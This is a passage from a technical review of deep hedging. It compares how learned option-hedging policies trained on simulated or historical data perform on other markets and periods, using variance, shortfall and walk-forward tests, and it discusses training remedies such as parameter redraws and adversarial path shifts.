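In that same year the policy reduced downside variance, which counts only bad outcomes, to 0.85 times the benchmark's, although the same trades had a higher variance than the benchmark. Dupret and colleagues found a similar split in a Heston market. For a one-month call, their network trained on expected shortfall had a 7% lower shortfall than a delta computed from the current volatility, but a 14% higher mean-square error. Reporting only the measure used in training will tend to favor the policy over a formula designed for a different objective.

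Cherrat and colleagues score each policy under several preferences, each represented as a set of weights on the outcomes sorted from worst to best. Expected shortfall over the worst tenth, for example, gives equal weight to every outcome in that tenth and none to the rest. The tester can therefore save one list of hedging errors per policy and score it under any such preference without running the hedge again.

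The table gives their results for the 30-day call on Black-Scholes paths, with ten trading dates and a trading cost of 1%. The figures are losses as a percentage of the stock price, before subtracting the premium, so lower is better. The mixed preference is the average of the expected shortfalls over the worst 1% and 10% of outcomes.

| Hedge | Worst half | Worst tenth | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
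| Trained for the worst half | 4.22 | 7.46 | 9.34 |
| Trained for the worst tenth | 4.57 | 5.25 | 5.70 |
| Trained for the mix | 4.64 | 5.31 | 5.64 |
| Black-Scholes delta | 4.96 | 5.98 | 6.59 |
| No hedge | 4.59 | 10.45 | 13.40 |

Each policy is the best under the preference it was trained for, including in the markets with random volatility and with jumps. The policy trained for the worst half is the best in the first column but worse than plain delta in the other two. Not hedging also beats delta in the first column, because delta hedging at a 1% trading cost spends more on trading than it saves in the worst half of outcomes. Beating delta under that preference is therefore weak evidence of a good hedge.

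The amount of risk a desk will accept has a similar effect. Sakuma ranks policies by their cost reserve but excludes any whose expected shortfall exceeds a chosen multiple of the reference band's. In the least liquid market, a learned rule won when the multiple was 1, and wide classical bands won at 1.2 and 1.5. *Beyond Expected Return* (2023) scores a policy by its average return minus a multiple of the spread of its returns. This multiple plays no part in training, so readers can choose it after all the runs are finished.

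Changing the parameters of the deployment model can also reverse a ranking. *Deep Hedging Bermudan Swaptions* (2024) retested a trained hedge for an interest-rate option after reversing the sign of every correlation between rates and volatility and halving the volatility of volatility. Reversing the correlation is a severe test. In the invented grid, P trained in B has a variance ratio of 1.19 at its training correlation of −0.9, but about 3.0 if the true correlation is +0.9. P trained in A has a ratio of 1.65 in both cases because its hedge does not correct for the correlation.

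To first order, the two versions of P are equally good when the true correlation is −0.45, half the training value. A tester who reported results only at −0.9 would recommend training in SABR, and one who reported results only at +0.9 would recommend Black-Scholes. It is better to choose a range of correlations before seeing any results, for example from past estimates for the asset, and to report the variance ratio across that range.

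## What other transfer tests found

Transfer tests of a learned hedge can change the simulator, the period or both. Hientzsch changed the simulator, moving policies from Black-Scholes to SABR paths. Tests of this kind show how a wrong model affects the hedge. Other tests train a policy on one stretch of real prices and trade it on a later one. These need no model, but the link between prices and volatility drifts over the years, so a policy trained on old data can also hedge poorly. Some tests change both, by training on a simulator fitted to past prices and trading on later real ones.

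### Moving a delta hedge from constant to random volatility

*Deep Hedging of Derivatives Using Reinforcement Learning* tests each learned policy only on the price process it was trained on, but it runs the delta hedge on both constant-volatility and SABR paths. The delta hedge results show how much the spread of hedging costs changes when only the market changes. The option is an at-the-money call, the stock drifts upward by 5% a year, and every trade costs 1% of its value. The SABR paths start at a volatility of 20%, with v = 0.6 and ρ = −0.4. The table gives the results for the three-month call with daily rebalancing, as percentages of the option price.

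| Market | Hedge | Mean cost | Standard deviation | Mean + 1.5 × SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant volatility | Delta | 91 | 29 | 134.5 |
| Constant volatility | Learned | 53 | 28 | 95 |
| SABR | Practitioner delta | 91 | 33 | 140.5 |
| SABR | Bartlett's delta | 91 | 35 | 143.5 |
| SABR | Learned | 46 | 38 | 103 |

The mean of 91% is almost entirely trading cost, because the study subtracts the option price from the cost of hedging. Daily delta hedging of a three-month call involves trading shares worth about 3.6 times the stock price. At a 1% trading cost, that comes to about 90% of the 3.99 premium. This check and the others in this part are new calculations from the earlier first-order formulas. Delta hedging requires about as much trading when volatility is random, so its average cost doesn't change.

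The standard deviation does rise, from 29% to 33% of the option price. If the new error is independent of the old one, its standard deviation is √(33² − 29²), or about 16%. The SABR formula for the practitioner delta predicts 17%. Daily rebalancing alone would cause a standard deviation of only 11%, so most of the original 29% comes from trading costs, which differ from path to path and hide much of the effect of random volatility.

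Bartlett's delta has a wider spread than the practitioner delta here, although it is the better hedge in SABR without trading costs. The last trade is a likely cause. A seller whose option ends in the money pays 1% of the share price to sell the share they hold, while a seller whose option lapses has nothing to sell. Trading costs therefore rise with the stock price, so the hedge with the smallest total spread holds more shares than one that ignores these costs. With a negative correlation, Bartlett's correction reduces the number of shares held. This should widen the spread by about one percentage point, which is the gap in six of the study's eight SABR comparisons. The gap is two points in the other two, including the one in the table.

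The learned policy in SABR has the widest spread of the three hedges and the best score. Its average cost is 45 points lower than the practitioner delta's, and its standard deviation is 5 points higher, which counts as 7.5 points in its objective. The gain is much smaller when the trader rebalances weekly, because there is less trading cost to save. The weekly policy has a mean of 42% and a standard deviation of 43%, against 55% and 35% for the practitioner delta. It saves 13 points of average cost, but the extra standard deviation counts as 12, so the score improves by only 0.5%. In Hientzsch's transfer test the policies also had a wider spread than Bartlett's delta, but their average cost was no lower.

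The scores include some training noise. A policy that may trade every day can copy one that trades every second day, so its score should never be worse. But for the one-month call under constant volatility, the daily policy scored 137, worse than the two-day policy's 134.5. That difference is nearly as large as the difference between the practitioner delta and Bartlett's delta in the table.

The study also trained policies on SABR paths while using the Black-Scholes formula with a fixed volatility of 20% to value the option in each day's reward. These policies did almost as well as those trained with the SABR value. The valuation only affects the day on which a gain or loss appears, not the total over the option's life. A wrong valuation model therefore does much less harm than wrong price paths, which train the policy on the wrong stock behaviour.

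### Running a policy at a volatility it never met

The simplest change of simulator keeps the Black-Scholes model and changes only its volatility. Zhao and Cai (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Deep Hedging via Linearized Objective Neural Network*, trained hedges on 30-day paths at a volatility of 10% and tested them at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. At a trading cost of 0.5%, they compared their network, which sets the width of a no-transaction band around the Black-Scholes delta, with two other learned hedges and plain delta hedging. Their network had the smallest expected shortfall over the worst tenth of outcomes at every volatility, and its plotted results stayed closest to zero.

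The choice of option weakens this test. The strike is 20% above the starting price, and at a volatility of 10% the stock has about one chance in ten billion of getting there in 30 days. The 10,000 training paths in each of 50 rounds almost certainly never included a payoff, so the best policy in training was to hold no stock. The paper's results leave out the premium, so a seller who never traded would score zero on every path without a payoff. The option ends in the money on about 0.07% of paths at 20% volatility, 1.5% at 30% and 5% at 40%. Results concentrated near zero may therefore show little more than that the policy rarely trades, and the paper doesn't include an unhedged seller in the comparison to rule this out. Zhao and Cai also tested a strike equal to the starting price, but only at the training volatility.

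The band also makes the result harder to interpret. If its center uses the test market's volatility, part of the policy adjusts to the new market without any learning.

Chen, Fu and colleagues ran a more demanding version of the test in *Hedging Barrier Options Using Reinforcement Learning*, using a down-and-in put, which becomes an ordinary put only if the stock price falls to a set barrier. Its delta jumps when the price crosses the barrier, so a delta hedger may have to make a large trade at a bad moment. In their example with a strike of 11 and ten days left, delta goes from −1.308 just above the barrier to −0.958 just below it.

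The policy was trained at a constant volatility of 30%, without trading costs, and then tested at other volatilities. It hedged a barrier option on 100 units of an asset priced at 10.6, with the barrier at 10, the strike at 10.8 and 20 days to expiry. The delta hedge used the true volatility, while the policy had no volatility input and was not retrained. The table gives the 95th-percentile loss, which 5% of paths exceed, and the expected shortfall, which is the average loss on those paths.

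| True volatility | 95th percentile, delta | 95th percentile, learned | Shortfall, delta | Shortfall, learned | Cut in shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.64 | 7.18 | 16.56 | 15.31 | 8% |
| 20% | 17.31 | 15.39 | 29.59 | 22.82 | 23% |
| 30% | 19.38 | 16.63 | 32.69 | 24.75 | 24% |
| 40% | 21.38 | 19.68 | 35.77 | 29.50 | 18% |
| 50% | 24.03 | 24.93 | 37.91 | 34.98 | 8% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the learned hedge is fairly robust to the assumed price process. It has a lower expected shortfall than delta even when the volatility is wrong by 20 points. But its advantage is largest at the training volatility and falls to a third of that at 10% and 50%, where the learned hedge also does worse than delta at the 95th percentile. The gain from handling the barrier well outweighs the loss from the wrong volatility, but the size of that loss is unknown without a policy trained at,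 say, 50% for comparison. Every simulated market in the test has constant volatility, so the result doesn't show how the hedge performs when its training model lacks a source of risk.

They also ran the hedges along two real S&P 500 price paths from the Covid crash of 2020. On the path from February 19 to March 18, the delta hedge lost 150.69 and the policy trained on expected shortfall lost 116.29. On the path from March 13 to April 13, which includes the rebound, the losses were 210.64 and 163.14. These figures suggest the policy holds up in a crisis, but a single path gives no measure of how much losses vary.

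In some settings the choice of simulator makes little difference. *Experimental Analysis of Deep Hedging Using Artificial Market Simulations* (2024) replaced the usual price formulas with an artificial market that reproduces typical patterns in real prices. In its tests, hedges trained in this market did almost as well as hedges trained on Black-Scholes or Heston paths, but fell short under certain conditions.

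### Simulated or real training data

Training on real option prices avoids the choice of model, because the prices already reflect any link between the stock and its volatility. But deep hedging usually trains one policy for one option with a given starting price, strike and expiry, and history contains too few examples of any one such option, as Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Risk Sensitive Contract-unified Reinforcement Learning Approach for Option Hedging*. They made the contract's terms inputs to the network so that a single policy could learn from many options at once.

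They trained and tested this policy on S&P 500 options from 2008 to 2017 and compared it with the Black-Scholes delta, a SABR delta and a third model's delta. In most groups of options the policy had a higher average profit and smaller tail losses, and the differences were statistically significant. It did worse for short-dated calls far in the money and puts far out of the money, perhaps because those groups had too little training data.

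Mikkilä and Kanniainen (2023), in *Empirical deep hedging*, trained a policy directly on intraday S&P 500 prices and option quotes, without any model of volatility or jumps. Its inputs are the ratio of index to strike, the time left, the current holding and the implied volatility. Its reward is the hedging profit minus a penalty on the profit's absolute size. Peng and colleagues describe the total reward over a five-day episode as a rough approximation of the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

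Mikkilä and Kanniainen trained one agent on market data and another on simulated data, then tested both on market data. The market-trained agent did better, which is good evidence against the simulator because that agent had only a limited supply of real data to learn from. *Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to At-the-Money S&P 500 Options Hedging* (2025) reports that learned hedges could also beat delta hedging, particularly when trading costs and liquidity were taken into account.

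A newer study separates the possible reasons. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker* (2026) trained the same algorithm in four environments and tested every version on market data from 2018 to 2023:

- S&P 500 option prices from 1996 to 2017
- Black-Scholes paths
- SABR paths
- a hybrid, with the real index history but option values from the Black-Scholes formula.

Trading costs, customer order arrivals and the test period were the same in all four environments. The policy trained on real option prices reduced expected shortfall by 3.1% relative to delta hedging and beat the policies trained in the other three environments. The hybrid environment contains the same index crashes, so its worse result suggests that policies also learn something useful from how option prices respond to crashes. But 3.1% is a small margin for one test path, and according to the study,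 the advantage depends on market conditions.

### From Heston paths to the S&P 500

*Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Colombi, Di Francesco and Rossi, 2026) changes the simulator and the period together and reports the standard deviation at each step. Its policy hedges a sold at-the-money call with the index and a second, longer-dated call, so it can offset volatility changes that the index alone can't.

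They fitted the Heston model to S&P 500 option prices on each of 251 trading days in 2018, generated 360,000 training paths from the 251 sets of parameters, and ran the policy on real prices from January 2019 to July 2022. The policy's only inputs are the index, the two option prices, its holdings and the times to expiry. These exclude the Heston variance, which no one can observe in a real market, but the option prices carry similar information. Trading costs are 0.01% for the index and 1% for the option.

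The benchmarks are the practitioner delta and delta-vega hedging, the usual two-option hedge based on the ratio of Black-Scholes vegas. The table gives standard deviations as percentages of the starting index level, and those for the learned policy are averages over four training runs. The last column is the learned policy's variance divided by that of the delta-vega hedge.

| Test data | Episodes | Delta only | Delta-vega | Learned | Variance ratio |
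|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Heston paths | 10,000 | 1.286 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.68 |
| S&P 500, all years | 1,193 | 1.174 | 0.560 | 0.484 | 0.75 |
| 2019 | 188 | 0.377 | 0.381 | 0.306 | 0.65 |
| 2020 | 211 | 2.182 | 1.032 | 0.718 | 0.48 |
| 2021 | 445 | 0.581 | 0.255 | 0.378 | 2.20 |
| 2022, to July | 349 | 0.319 | 0.365 | 0.458 | 1.57 |

Over the whole period, the transfer looks successful. The policy's standard deviation is nearly the same on real prices as on new Heston paths, and its variance is smaller than the delta-vega hedge's on both. The yearly figures are less favorable. The policy's advantage comes from 2019 and the crash of 2020. In 2021, the policy's variance was more than twice the delta-vega hedge's. In 2022, the policy had the largest variance of the three hedges, and plain delta hedging had the smallest. Outside 2020, the delta-vega hedge's standard deviation was about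 28% lower than delta hedging's, and the learned policy's was about 19% lower.

The holdings explain much of this pattern. In the Heston model, a jump in volatility fades with time, so the implied volatility of a short-dated option reacts more strongly than that of a long-dated one. A hedge based on the model therefore needs more of the long-dated option to offset the same shock. On simulated paths, the Heston hedge holds 0.96 of the second option on average and the practitioner hedge holds 0.70. The learned policy holds 0.76 on simulated paths and 0.77 on real data, so it kept part of the Heston correction when applied to the real market.

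In 2020 the policy held 20% more of the second option than the delta-vega hedge did. This gave it a net vega of about 18% of the sold option's, so it gained when volatility rose. It made an average profit of 0.07% that year, against an average loss of 0.32% for the delta-vega hedge. This extra vega helps in a crash but adds risk in a quiet year, which fits the 2021 results. One crash isn't enough to tell whether the Heston correction was right or the policy made a lucky bet on volatility.

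The 1,193 episodes also contain less information than 1,193 independent ones would, because they come from only 15 separate 60-day windows and all the options in a window follow the same index path. With 15 independent observations, the standard error of the policy's mean profit is about 0.484/√15 = 0.125, more than twice the mean of 0.051. Colombi and colleagues make the same point and rely on the spread instead. But each year has only three or four windows, so the yearly variance ratios are rough too.

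The test did not include either a policy trained on S&P 500 data or a run of the Heston model's own hedge on the real prices, so it does not show how much performance the learned policy lost by training on Heston paths. It shows only that the policy was competitive with a common trading rule, which is not the variance-optimal hedge.

An earlier experiment in the same paper shows why a benchmark's trading costs matter. On paths from a single Heston model without trading costs, the policy closely reproduced the model's own delta-vega hedge. With the same trading costs as in the S&P 500 test, the policy's average loss was less than half that of the model hedge (0.080 against 0.170), but its standard deviation was higher (0.429 against 0.249). As on the SABR paths with a 1% trading cost, the policy traded less and so had more variable results. At this cost level, it scored slightly below the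 model hedge on the objective that Colombi and colleagues used to train it.

### Nine years of walk-forward tests

Zernikov changed only the time period, using a walk-forward test, which trains on past data, tests on the next stretch and then moves forward in time. For each test year from 2015 to 2023, Zernikov trained on all data up to two years earlier and used the year in between to choose among versions of the policy. Each episode follows a call option for 21 trading days. The portfolio owns the call and shorts the index against it, with daily rebalancing and no trading costs.

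The policy held a smaller short position than the Black-Scholes delta in every test year. The table gives the average difference and the ratios of the policy's variance and downside variance to those of the Black-Scholes hedge.

| Test year | Policy's hedge ratio minus delta | Variance ratio | Downside variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | −0.036 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| 2016 | −0.035 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
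| 2017 | −0.009 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| 2018 | −0.026 | 1.01 | 0.63 |
| 2019 | −0.027 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| 2020 | −0.052 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 2021 | −0.033 | 1.15 | 0.64 |
| 2022 | −0.045 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 2023 | −0.019 | 1.69 | 0.85 |

The number of episodes again overstates the evidence. The 2023 test has 632 of them, but a year has room for only 12 separate 21-day windows. Zernikov therefore uses a two-stage bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data in the same groups in which the market produced them:

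1. Draw windows at random from the test year, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Within each window drawn, draw options at random, also with replacement.
3. Compute the variance ratio on the new sample, and repeat many times. The range of the results gives a confidence interval.

Resampling single options would treat options on the same index path as independent and make the confidence interval too narrow. With the two-stage bootstrap, the reduction in downside variance is significant at the 5% level in seven of the nine years. Ordinary variance differs significantly from the benchmark's only in 2023, when it is higher. The bootstrap measures uncertainty from the test data but not from training, so Zernikov also trained two more policies for each year with different random seeds. Variance in 2023 was higher than the benchmark's in all three runs.

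The hedge ratio in 2023 was only 0.019 below delta, one of the smallest differences in the table, but the variance ratio was the worst because the delta hedge left so little variance that year. The option's gains and losses had a variance of 5.713 and those of the short index position 5.254, and the two cancelled almost completely. Index moves alone explained 86% of the changes in option prices. The correlation between index returns and changes in implied volatility was only −0.08, so a smaller hedge had almost no volatility effect to correct, but the policy still applied the correction it had learned from earlier years.

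In 2022 the index fell by 19.9%, and both the index and the call lost value on 54.7% of the trading intervals. In those intervals, the Black-Scholes short position recovered about 101% of the call's loss, while the policy's smaller short position recovered only 92%. The policy's variance was not significantly different from the benchmark's, but the policy did significantly worse on the daily shortfalls that its training had penalized. That was also the only year in which its average profit was below the benchmark's. Because the policy shorted less, part of its average gain in the other eight years probably came from the market's direction.

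Zernikov then held each trained policy fixed and ran it on every later year up to 2023, which gave 45 combinations of policy and test year. Ordinary variance was significantly higher than the benchmark's in 17 and lower in 10. Downside variance was lower in 36 and never significantly higher. The protection against losses therefore lasted longer than any reduction in ordinary variance.

Zernikov compared the policy with a simple formula, Hull and White's three-coefficient correction, fitted to the year before each test year. The formula's ordinary variance was about 4% lower than the policy's on average, but its downside variance was 28% higher. The policy's advantage therefore came from an objective that ignores gains, not from a better estimate of the variance-minimizing hedge.

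### Where the results conflict, and which tests measured the spread

In the market tests, the policies kept hedging as they had learned to in training. The Heston-trained policy held extra long-dated options on real data, and the market-trained policy kept a reduced hedge in a year when the reason for it had almost disappeared. In the calm market of 2021, Colombi and colleagues' policy had a variance 120% higher than its benchmark, and Zernikov's policy had a variance 15% higher than its own benchmark.

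In 2022, Colombi and colleagues' policy had 57% more variance than its benchmark, while Zernikov's had 11% less. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the policies trade different instruments, one hedges a sold call and the other a purchased call, and Colombi and colleagues' data stop in July. But given the difference, a trader can't use either result to predict how learned hedges in general behave in a falling market.

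Researchers also disagree about simulators. In Mikkilä and Kanniainen's study and the market-maker study, training on real prices gave better results. Colombi and colleagues prefer simulation because real data are scarce and come from a single history, while a simulator can produce any number of paths under chosen conditions and lets the tester check the policy against a known answer. Zernikov's 2023 result partly supports them, since real data from earlier years also misled a policy. But a simulator fitted to one year has the same problem, as the results for 2021 show.

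Many of the favorable results don't answer the question of spread, because the studies measured something else.

| Test | Learned policy trained on | Run on | Main measures of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Hedging of Derivatives Using Reinforcement Learning* | Each test market separately | Black-Scholes, SABR | Standard deviation |
| Zhao and Cai | Volatility of 10% | Volatility of 10% to 40% | Expected shortfall, entropic risk, plots |
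| Chen and colleagues | Volatility of 30% | Volatility of 10% to 50% | 95th percentile, expected shortfall |
| Peng and colleagues | S&P 500 options | Held-out S&P 500 options | Tail losses |
| *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker* | Real prices and three simulators | S&P 500 options, 2018–2023 | Expected shortfall |
| Colombi and colleagues | Heston, fitted to 2018 | S&P 500 options, 2019–2022 | Standard deviation, expected shortfall |
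| Zernikov | S&P 500 options, earlier years | S&P 500 options, next test year | Variance and downside variance ratios |

A smaller expected shortfall does not imply a smaller standard deviation. In 2023, Zernikov's policy lost less on average than the benchmark in the worst 5% of episodes, although its variance was higher. Chen and colleagues' finding that learned hedges are robust therefore applies to large losses, and their policy could still have had a higher standard deviation than delta hedging at the wrong volatility.

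Of the three studies in the table that report a standard deviation or variance, only Colombi and colleagues' does so for a learned policy tested outside its training simulator. Their estimates come from 15 windows of market data. Outside 2020, the policy reduced the standard deviation less than delta-vega hedging did.

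## Training changes that narrow the spread

A seller who hedges with the stock once a day can't train away the volatility risk that the stock doesn't cover, or the error from trading at intervals. A badly trained network needs a better training method before anything else. Changes to the inputs and the training paths address the remaining causes, which are hidden volatility and a training model that differs from the market. For the 30-day call on SABR paths that start at 20% volatility, those causes add only about 2% to the standard deviation. They add far more when the market starts somewhere else. A seller who hedges that call for 20% volatility in a market where volatility is a constant 40% has a standard deviation of about 1.4, against 0.72 for a seller who hedges for 40%. (The figures for the 30-day call here are new calculations from the earlier formulas.)

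### Adding volatility to the inputs

The simplest remedy for hidden volatility is to add the option's current implied volatility to the inputs, as Mikkilä and Kanniainen did. Colombi and colleagues used option prices instead. In their first simulations the strike was always 100, so the network can compute an option's implied volatility from its price, the index level and the time left. Without trading costs, their policy closely matched the Heston model's own delta-vega hedge, which trades the underlying asset and one longer-dated option and is variance-optimal apart from the error of trading at intervals. They did not compare it with a policy that lacked option prices, so the test shows that these inputs are enough but not how much variance they remove.

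A simulator can also supply a volatility that nobody can observe in a real market. According to Colombi and colleagues, Giurca and Borovkova (2021) gave the policy the Heston model's current variance during training but replaced it with the VIX on S&P 500 data. The VIX is an index of the volatility that option prices imply for the next 30 days. In the Heston model a shock to variance fades, so a 30-day average moves less than the current value. A policy trained on the current value will therefore tend to underreact to a jump when it receives the VIX. Training on the quantity that will be available in the market is safer.

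Without option quotes, the policy has to estimate volatility from past returns. An estimate from n daily returns has a standard error of about 1/√(2n) of its value. With 32 days of returns and a volatility of 20%, that is 2.5 percentage points. Mueller, Akkari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity*, used a recurrent network, which carries a memory of the path. They trained small separate networks to estimate the simulator's volatility from that memory. These estimates became more accurate as the hedging policy trained, although the training objective depended only on the hedge. The policy could instead take a rolling volatility estimate as an input in place of the raw returns.

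Hientzsch's SABR paths all start at 20% volatility, so a policy trained on them faces no uncertainty about volatility on the first day and more as the option ages, whereas a trader is about equally unsure every day. Mueller and colleagues recommend starting each simulated path at a random volatility some time before the option is sold, and letting the policy observe the returns before it trades.

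### Drawing the parameters once, daily or occasionally

The usual way to avoid relying on one training model is to train on several. Giurca and Borovkova trained on paths from both Black-Scholes and Heston models, and Colombi and colleagues report that the resulting delta hedge transferred successfully to S&P 500 options. But a mixture covers only the markets it includes. In Colombi and colleagues' 251 sets of Heston parameters, the price-volatility correlation ranged from −0.90 to −0.63, while Zernikov measured a correlation of −0.08 between index returns and implied-volatility changes in 2023.

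How the simulator draws the parameters matters as much as their range. Suppose volatility is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, and the simulator draws it once per path. A typical daily move is 0.6% on the low-volatility paths and 1.9% on the high-volatility paths, so a policy that observes returns can soon tell which kind of path it is on. It then hedges as if volatility could not change.

If the simulator redraws volatility every day, calm and turbulent days average out. Over 30 days the average variance corresponds to a volatility of 22%, and about two paths in three fall between 21% and 24%. Almost every path therefore resembles a 22% market with a few more large moves. Training almost never includes a whole month at 10% or 30%, and past returns give the policy no information about tomorrow's volatility.

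The earlier form of robust deep hedging redraws the model parameters each day. In *Robust deep hedging*, Lütkebohmert, Schmidt and Sester (2021) trained policies under uncertainty about the parameters of a class of models that includes Black-Scholes. They report that their policies beat existing hedges on simulated and real data, particularly in very volatile periods. Mueller and colleagues argue that redrawing parameters independently each day can produce overly conservative strategies.

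Their alternative is to redraw the volatility occasionally. Each day the simulator has a 1% chance of drawing a new volatility from the same distribution, so about half of their 64-day paths contain no redraw. The policy can still learn from recent returns, but older returns gradually become less informative about the current volatility. They call the underlying principle stationary ambiguity, meaning that the policy's uncertainty about the hidden parameter may rise and fall with the market but doesn't shrink systematically as the option nears expiry.

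One test compared the two kinds of training on straddles (a call plus a put with the same strike) by changing volatility just as the hedge began. The policy trained with one draw per path had adapted to the old volatility over 64 days of returns, and its largest losses came when volatility went from low to high. The policy trained with occasional redraws depended much less on the returns from before the change.

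The table gives these results and those of two similar tests, one with a hidden price-volatility correlation in a Heston market and one with an option on the worse of two stocks. The score is an average loss weighted toward worse outcomes, as a percentage of the stock price and before subtracting the premium. The first figure in each cell is for one draw per path and the second is for occasional redraws.

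| Hidden parameter | Parameter never changes | Case that most favors redraws | Case that most favors one draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility | 10.31, 10.33 | 16.42, 14.94 | 5.42, 5.93 |
| Price-volatility correlation | 19.85, 19.87 | 18.47, 16.98 | 21.41, 21.46 |
| Two volatilities and their correlation | 2.61, 2.63 | 4.77, 3.79 | 0.81, 1.16 |

If the parameter never changes, occasional redraws during training raise the loss by 0.1% to 0.8%, in a simulator that favors the policy trained without them. The average also doesn't show much of the benefit of redraws, because the two policies perform almost identically until the tester changes the parameter. The correlation results are relevant to Bartlett's delta because its correction depends on correlation. When the correlation changes, redraws cut the loss by 8% in the best case and barely raise it in the worst.

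The volatility tests use the Black-Scholes delta at the true volatility as a benchmark, which is close to variance-optimal. A hedge that always used the average volatility came close to this benchmark when volatility was near the average, but did much worse in turbulent markets. Both mixed-training policies did far better than that hedge in turbulent markets, but slightly worse when volatility was between about 12% and 17%. Mueller and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained on variance instead of the weighted loss.

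### The S&P 100 backtest

Mueller and colleagues then tested the policies on real prices. They took the stocks that made up the S&P 100 at the end of 2015, fitted a distribution of volatilities to prices from 2006 to 2015, and trained on driftless Black-Scholes paths with volatility drawn from that distribution. They tested on prices from 2016 to 2025, with ten kinds of option, each lasting 128 trading days. The policies received 32 days of prices before the first trade. The benchmarks were Black-Scholes deltas with volatility estimated from each stock's past returns, weighted either equally or more heavily towards recent days.

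For the plain call, the put, the straddle and the strangle (a put and a call with different strikes), all four hedges had similar tail-weighted losses, and the policy trained with one draw per path did slightly better than the others. For the other six options, which include digital and barrier contracts, the policy trained with occasional redraws always had the lowest loss, often by a wide margin. In the tenth of periods when volatility changed most, Mueller and colleagues found that the policy with occasional redraws again did best overall, while the policy with one draw did worse than the recency-weighted delta on five of the ten options.

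For a plain call, the backtest gives little reason to prefer one kind of randomization over another. It mainly measures tail losses, and neither benchmark uses option prices or corrects for the link between price and volatility, so the test has no variance-optimal hedge as a benchmark. Ten years of data also contain only about 20 non-overlapping 128-day periods, however many stocks the test pools.

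### Training against nearby worst cases

Mixed training protects against the markets that the tester thought to include. Adversarial training instead searches for the harmful ones near the training model. He, Sutter and Gonon (2025), in *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, do this in four steps:

1. Define a ball of nearby distributions. Take the training paths and allow each one to shift, measuring the shift by the largest change in price on any day. The ball contains every set of shifted paths whose average shift, in a suitable sense, is at most δ. This is a simplified form of a Wasserstein ball, named after a distance that measures how far paths must move to turn one distribution into another.
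2. Find the worst case inside the ball. Hold the network's weights fixed and compute how the loss responds to each day's price on each path. Move every price a little in the direction that raises the loss, with larger moves on the more sensitive paths. If the paths leave the ball, scale the shifts back, then repeat.
3. Update the policy. Hold the shifted paths fixed and adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the original and the shifted paths together.
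4. Return to step 2, because a changed policy has a different worst case.

On Heston paths, small price shifts raised an ordinary policy's expected shortfall from 1.93 without a shift to 2.47 at δ = 0.1 and 4.59 at δ = 0.3. Part of the increase comes from trading at worse prices. Raising the price by δ on days when the hedger buys, and lowering it by δ on days when the hedger sells, costs δ for every share traded. Daily delta hedging of the 30-day call trades about 1.7 shares between the first purchase and the final sale, so δ = 0.1 costs about 0.17 per option. To a first approximation, the attack acts as a trading cost, but it can also distort the network's hedges because the shifted prices are among its inputs.

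The gain from adversarial training depended on the number of training paths. With 5,000 paths, the average expected shortfall on a million new paths was 2.86 for the adversarial policies and 6.21 for the ordinary ones. Among ordinary policies trained on different sets of 5,000 paths, the worst had an expected shortfall of 10.62, compared with 3.60 for the worst adversarial policy. With 100,000 paths, all the policies had an expected shortfall of about 1.95, so adversarial training did not visibly worsen results in the training model.

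He and colleagues also tested the policies in 100 markets whose parameters differed from the training values by up to 10%, and found the same pattern. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from less overfitting to a small sample, which is a form of training error. A tester whose simulator can produce unlimited paths may get the same benefit by training on more of them. The comparison is between learned policies and uses a tail loss, so it doesn't measure variance or distance from the best possible hedge.

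They also compared their method with that of Lütkebohmert and colleagues on five large US stocks. They fitted a model to prices up to March 8, 2020, and hedged along the actual price path that followed, which began in the Covid crash. "Random parameters" below means Lütkebohmert and colleagues' method, with parameter ranges taken from estimates over earlier periods. The figures are profits or losses, with each stock price scaled to start at 10.

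| Training | Apple | Amazon | Berkshire | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, fixed parameters | −2.26 | −0.98 | −2.09 | −1.28 | −4.34 |
| Ordinary, random parameters | −0.83 | −0.85 | −0.28 | 0.03 | −0.22 |
| Adversarial, fixed parameters | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.13 | −0.46 | −0.56 |
| Adversarial, random parameters | −0.74 | −0.86 | −0.29 | 0.20 | −0.14 |

Random parameters and adversarial training each reduce the loss for every stock compared with ordinary training. Averaged over the five stocks, the loss falls from 2.19 to 0.43 with random parameters and to 0.40 with adversarial training. Using both lowers the average to 0.37, but for Amazon and Berkshire the result is slightly worse than with random parameters alone. Each stock's loss comes from a single path, and all five paths include the same crash, so the table is evidence about losses in a crisis but can't measure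 the spread.

### Training for a market that keeps changing

Schneider, Looser and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets*, extend the method to markets that drift over time. Their adversary can shift the paths and also give more weight to those on which the policy loses most. For small changes, with the usual Kullback-Leibler measure of reweighting, they prove that

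worst-case loss ≈ average loss + ε × (sensitivity to path shifts) + √(2τ) × (standard deviation of the loss across paths),

where ε limits the shifts and τ limits the reweighting. Training against reweighting is thus close to adding a penalty on dispersion to the average loss. The dispersion is that of the training loss, which in their experiments is a tail measure and not the plain hedging error. The approximation is for small budgets, while the values of τ that they selected in their main test, from 0.6 to 1.2, are not small.

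That test uses a Heston market in which the stock's drift and the long-run variance change steadily over eight blocks of paths. The first five blocks were used for training, the sixth for choosing settings and the last two for testing. The table gives expected shortfall, averaged over five training runs, and the mean profit in the final block.

| Training | Validation | Near future | Far future | Mean profit, far future |
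|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.87 | 7.95 | 8.99 | −4.53 |
| Reweighting only | 6.32 | 7.24 | 8.13 | −4.56 |
| Path shifts only | 6.25 | 7.05 | 7.81 | −4.59 |
| Both | 6.01 | 6.64 | 7.27 | −4.57 |
| Both, with more weight on recent blocks | 5.95 | 6.60 | 7.22 | −4.58 |

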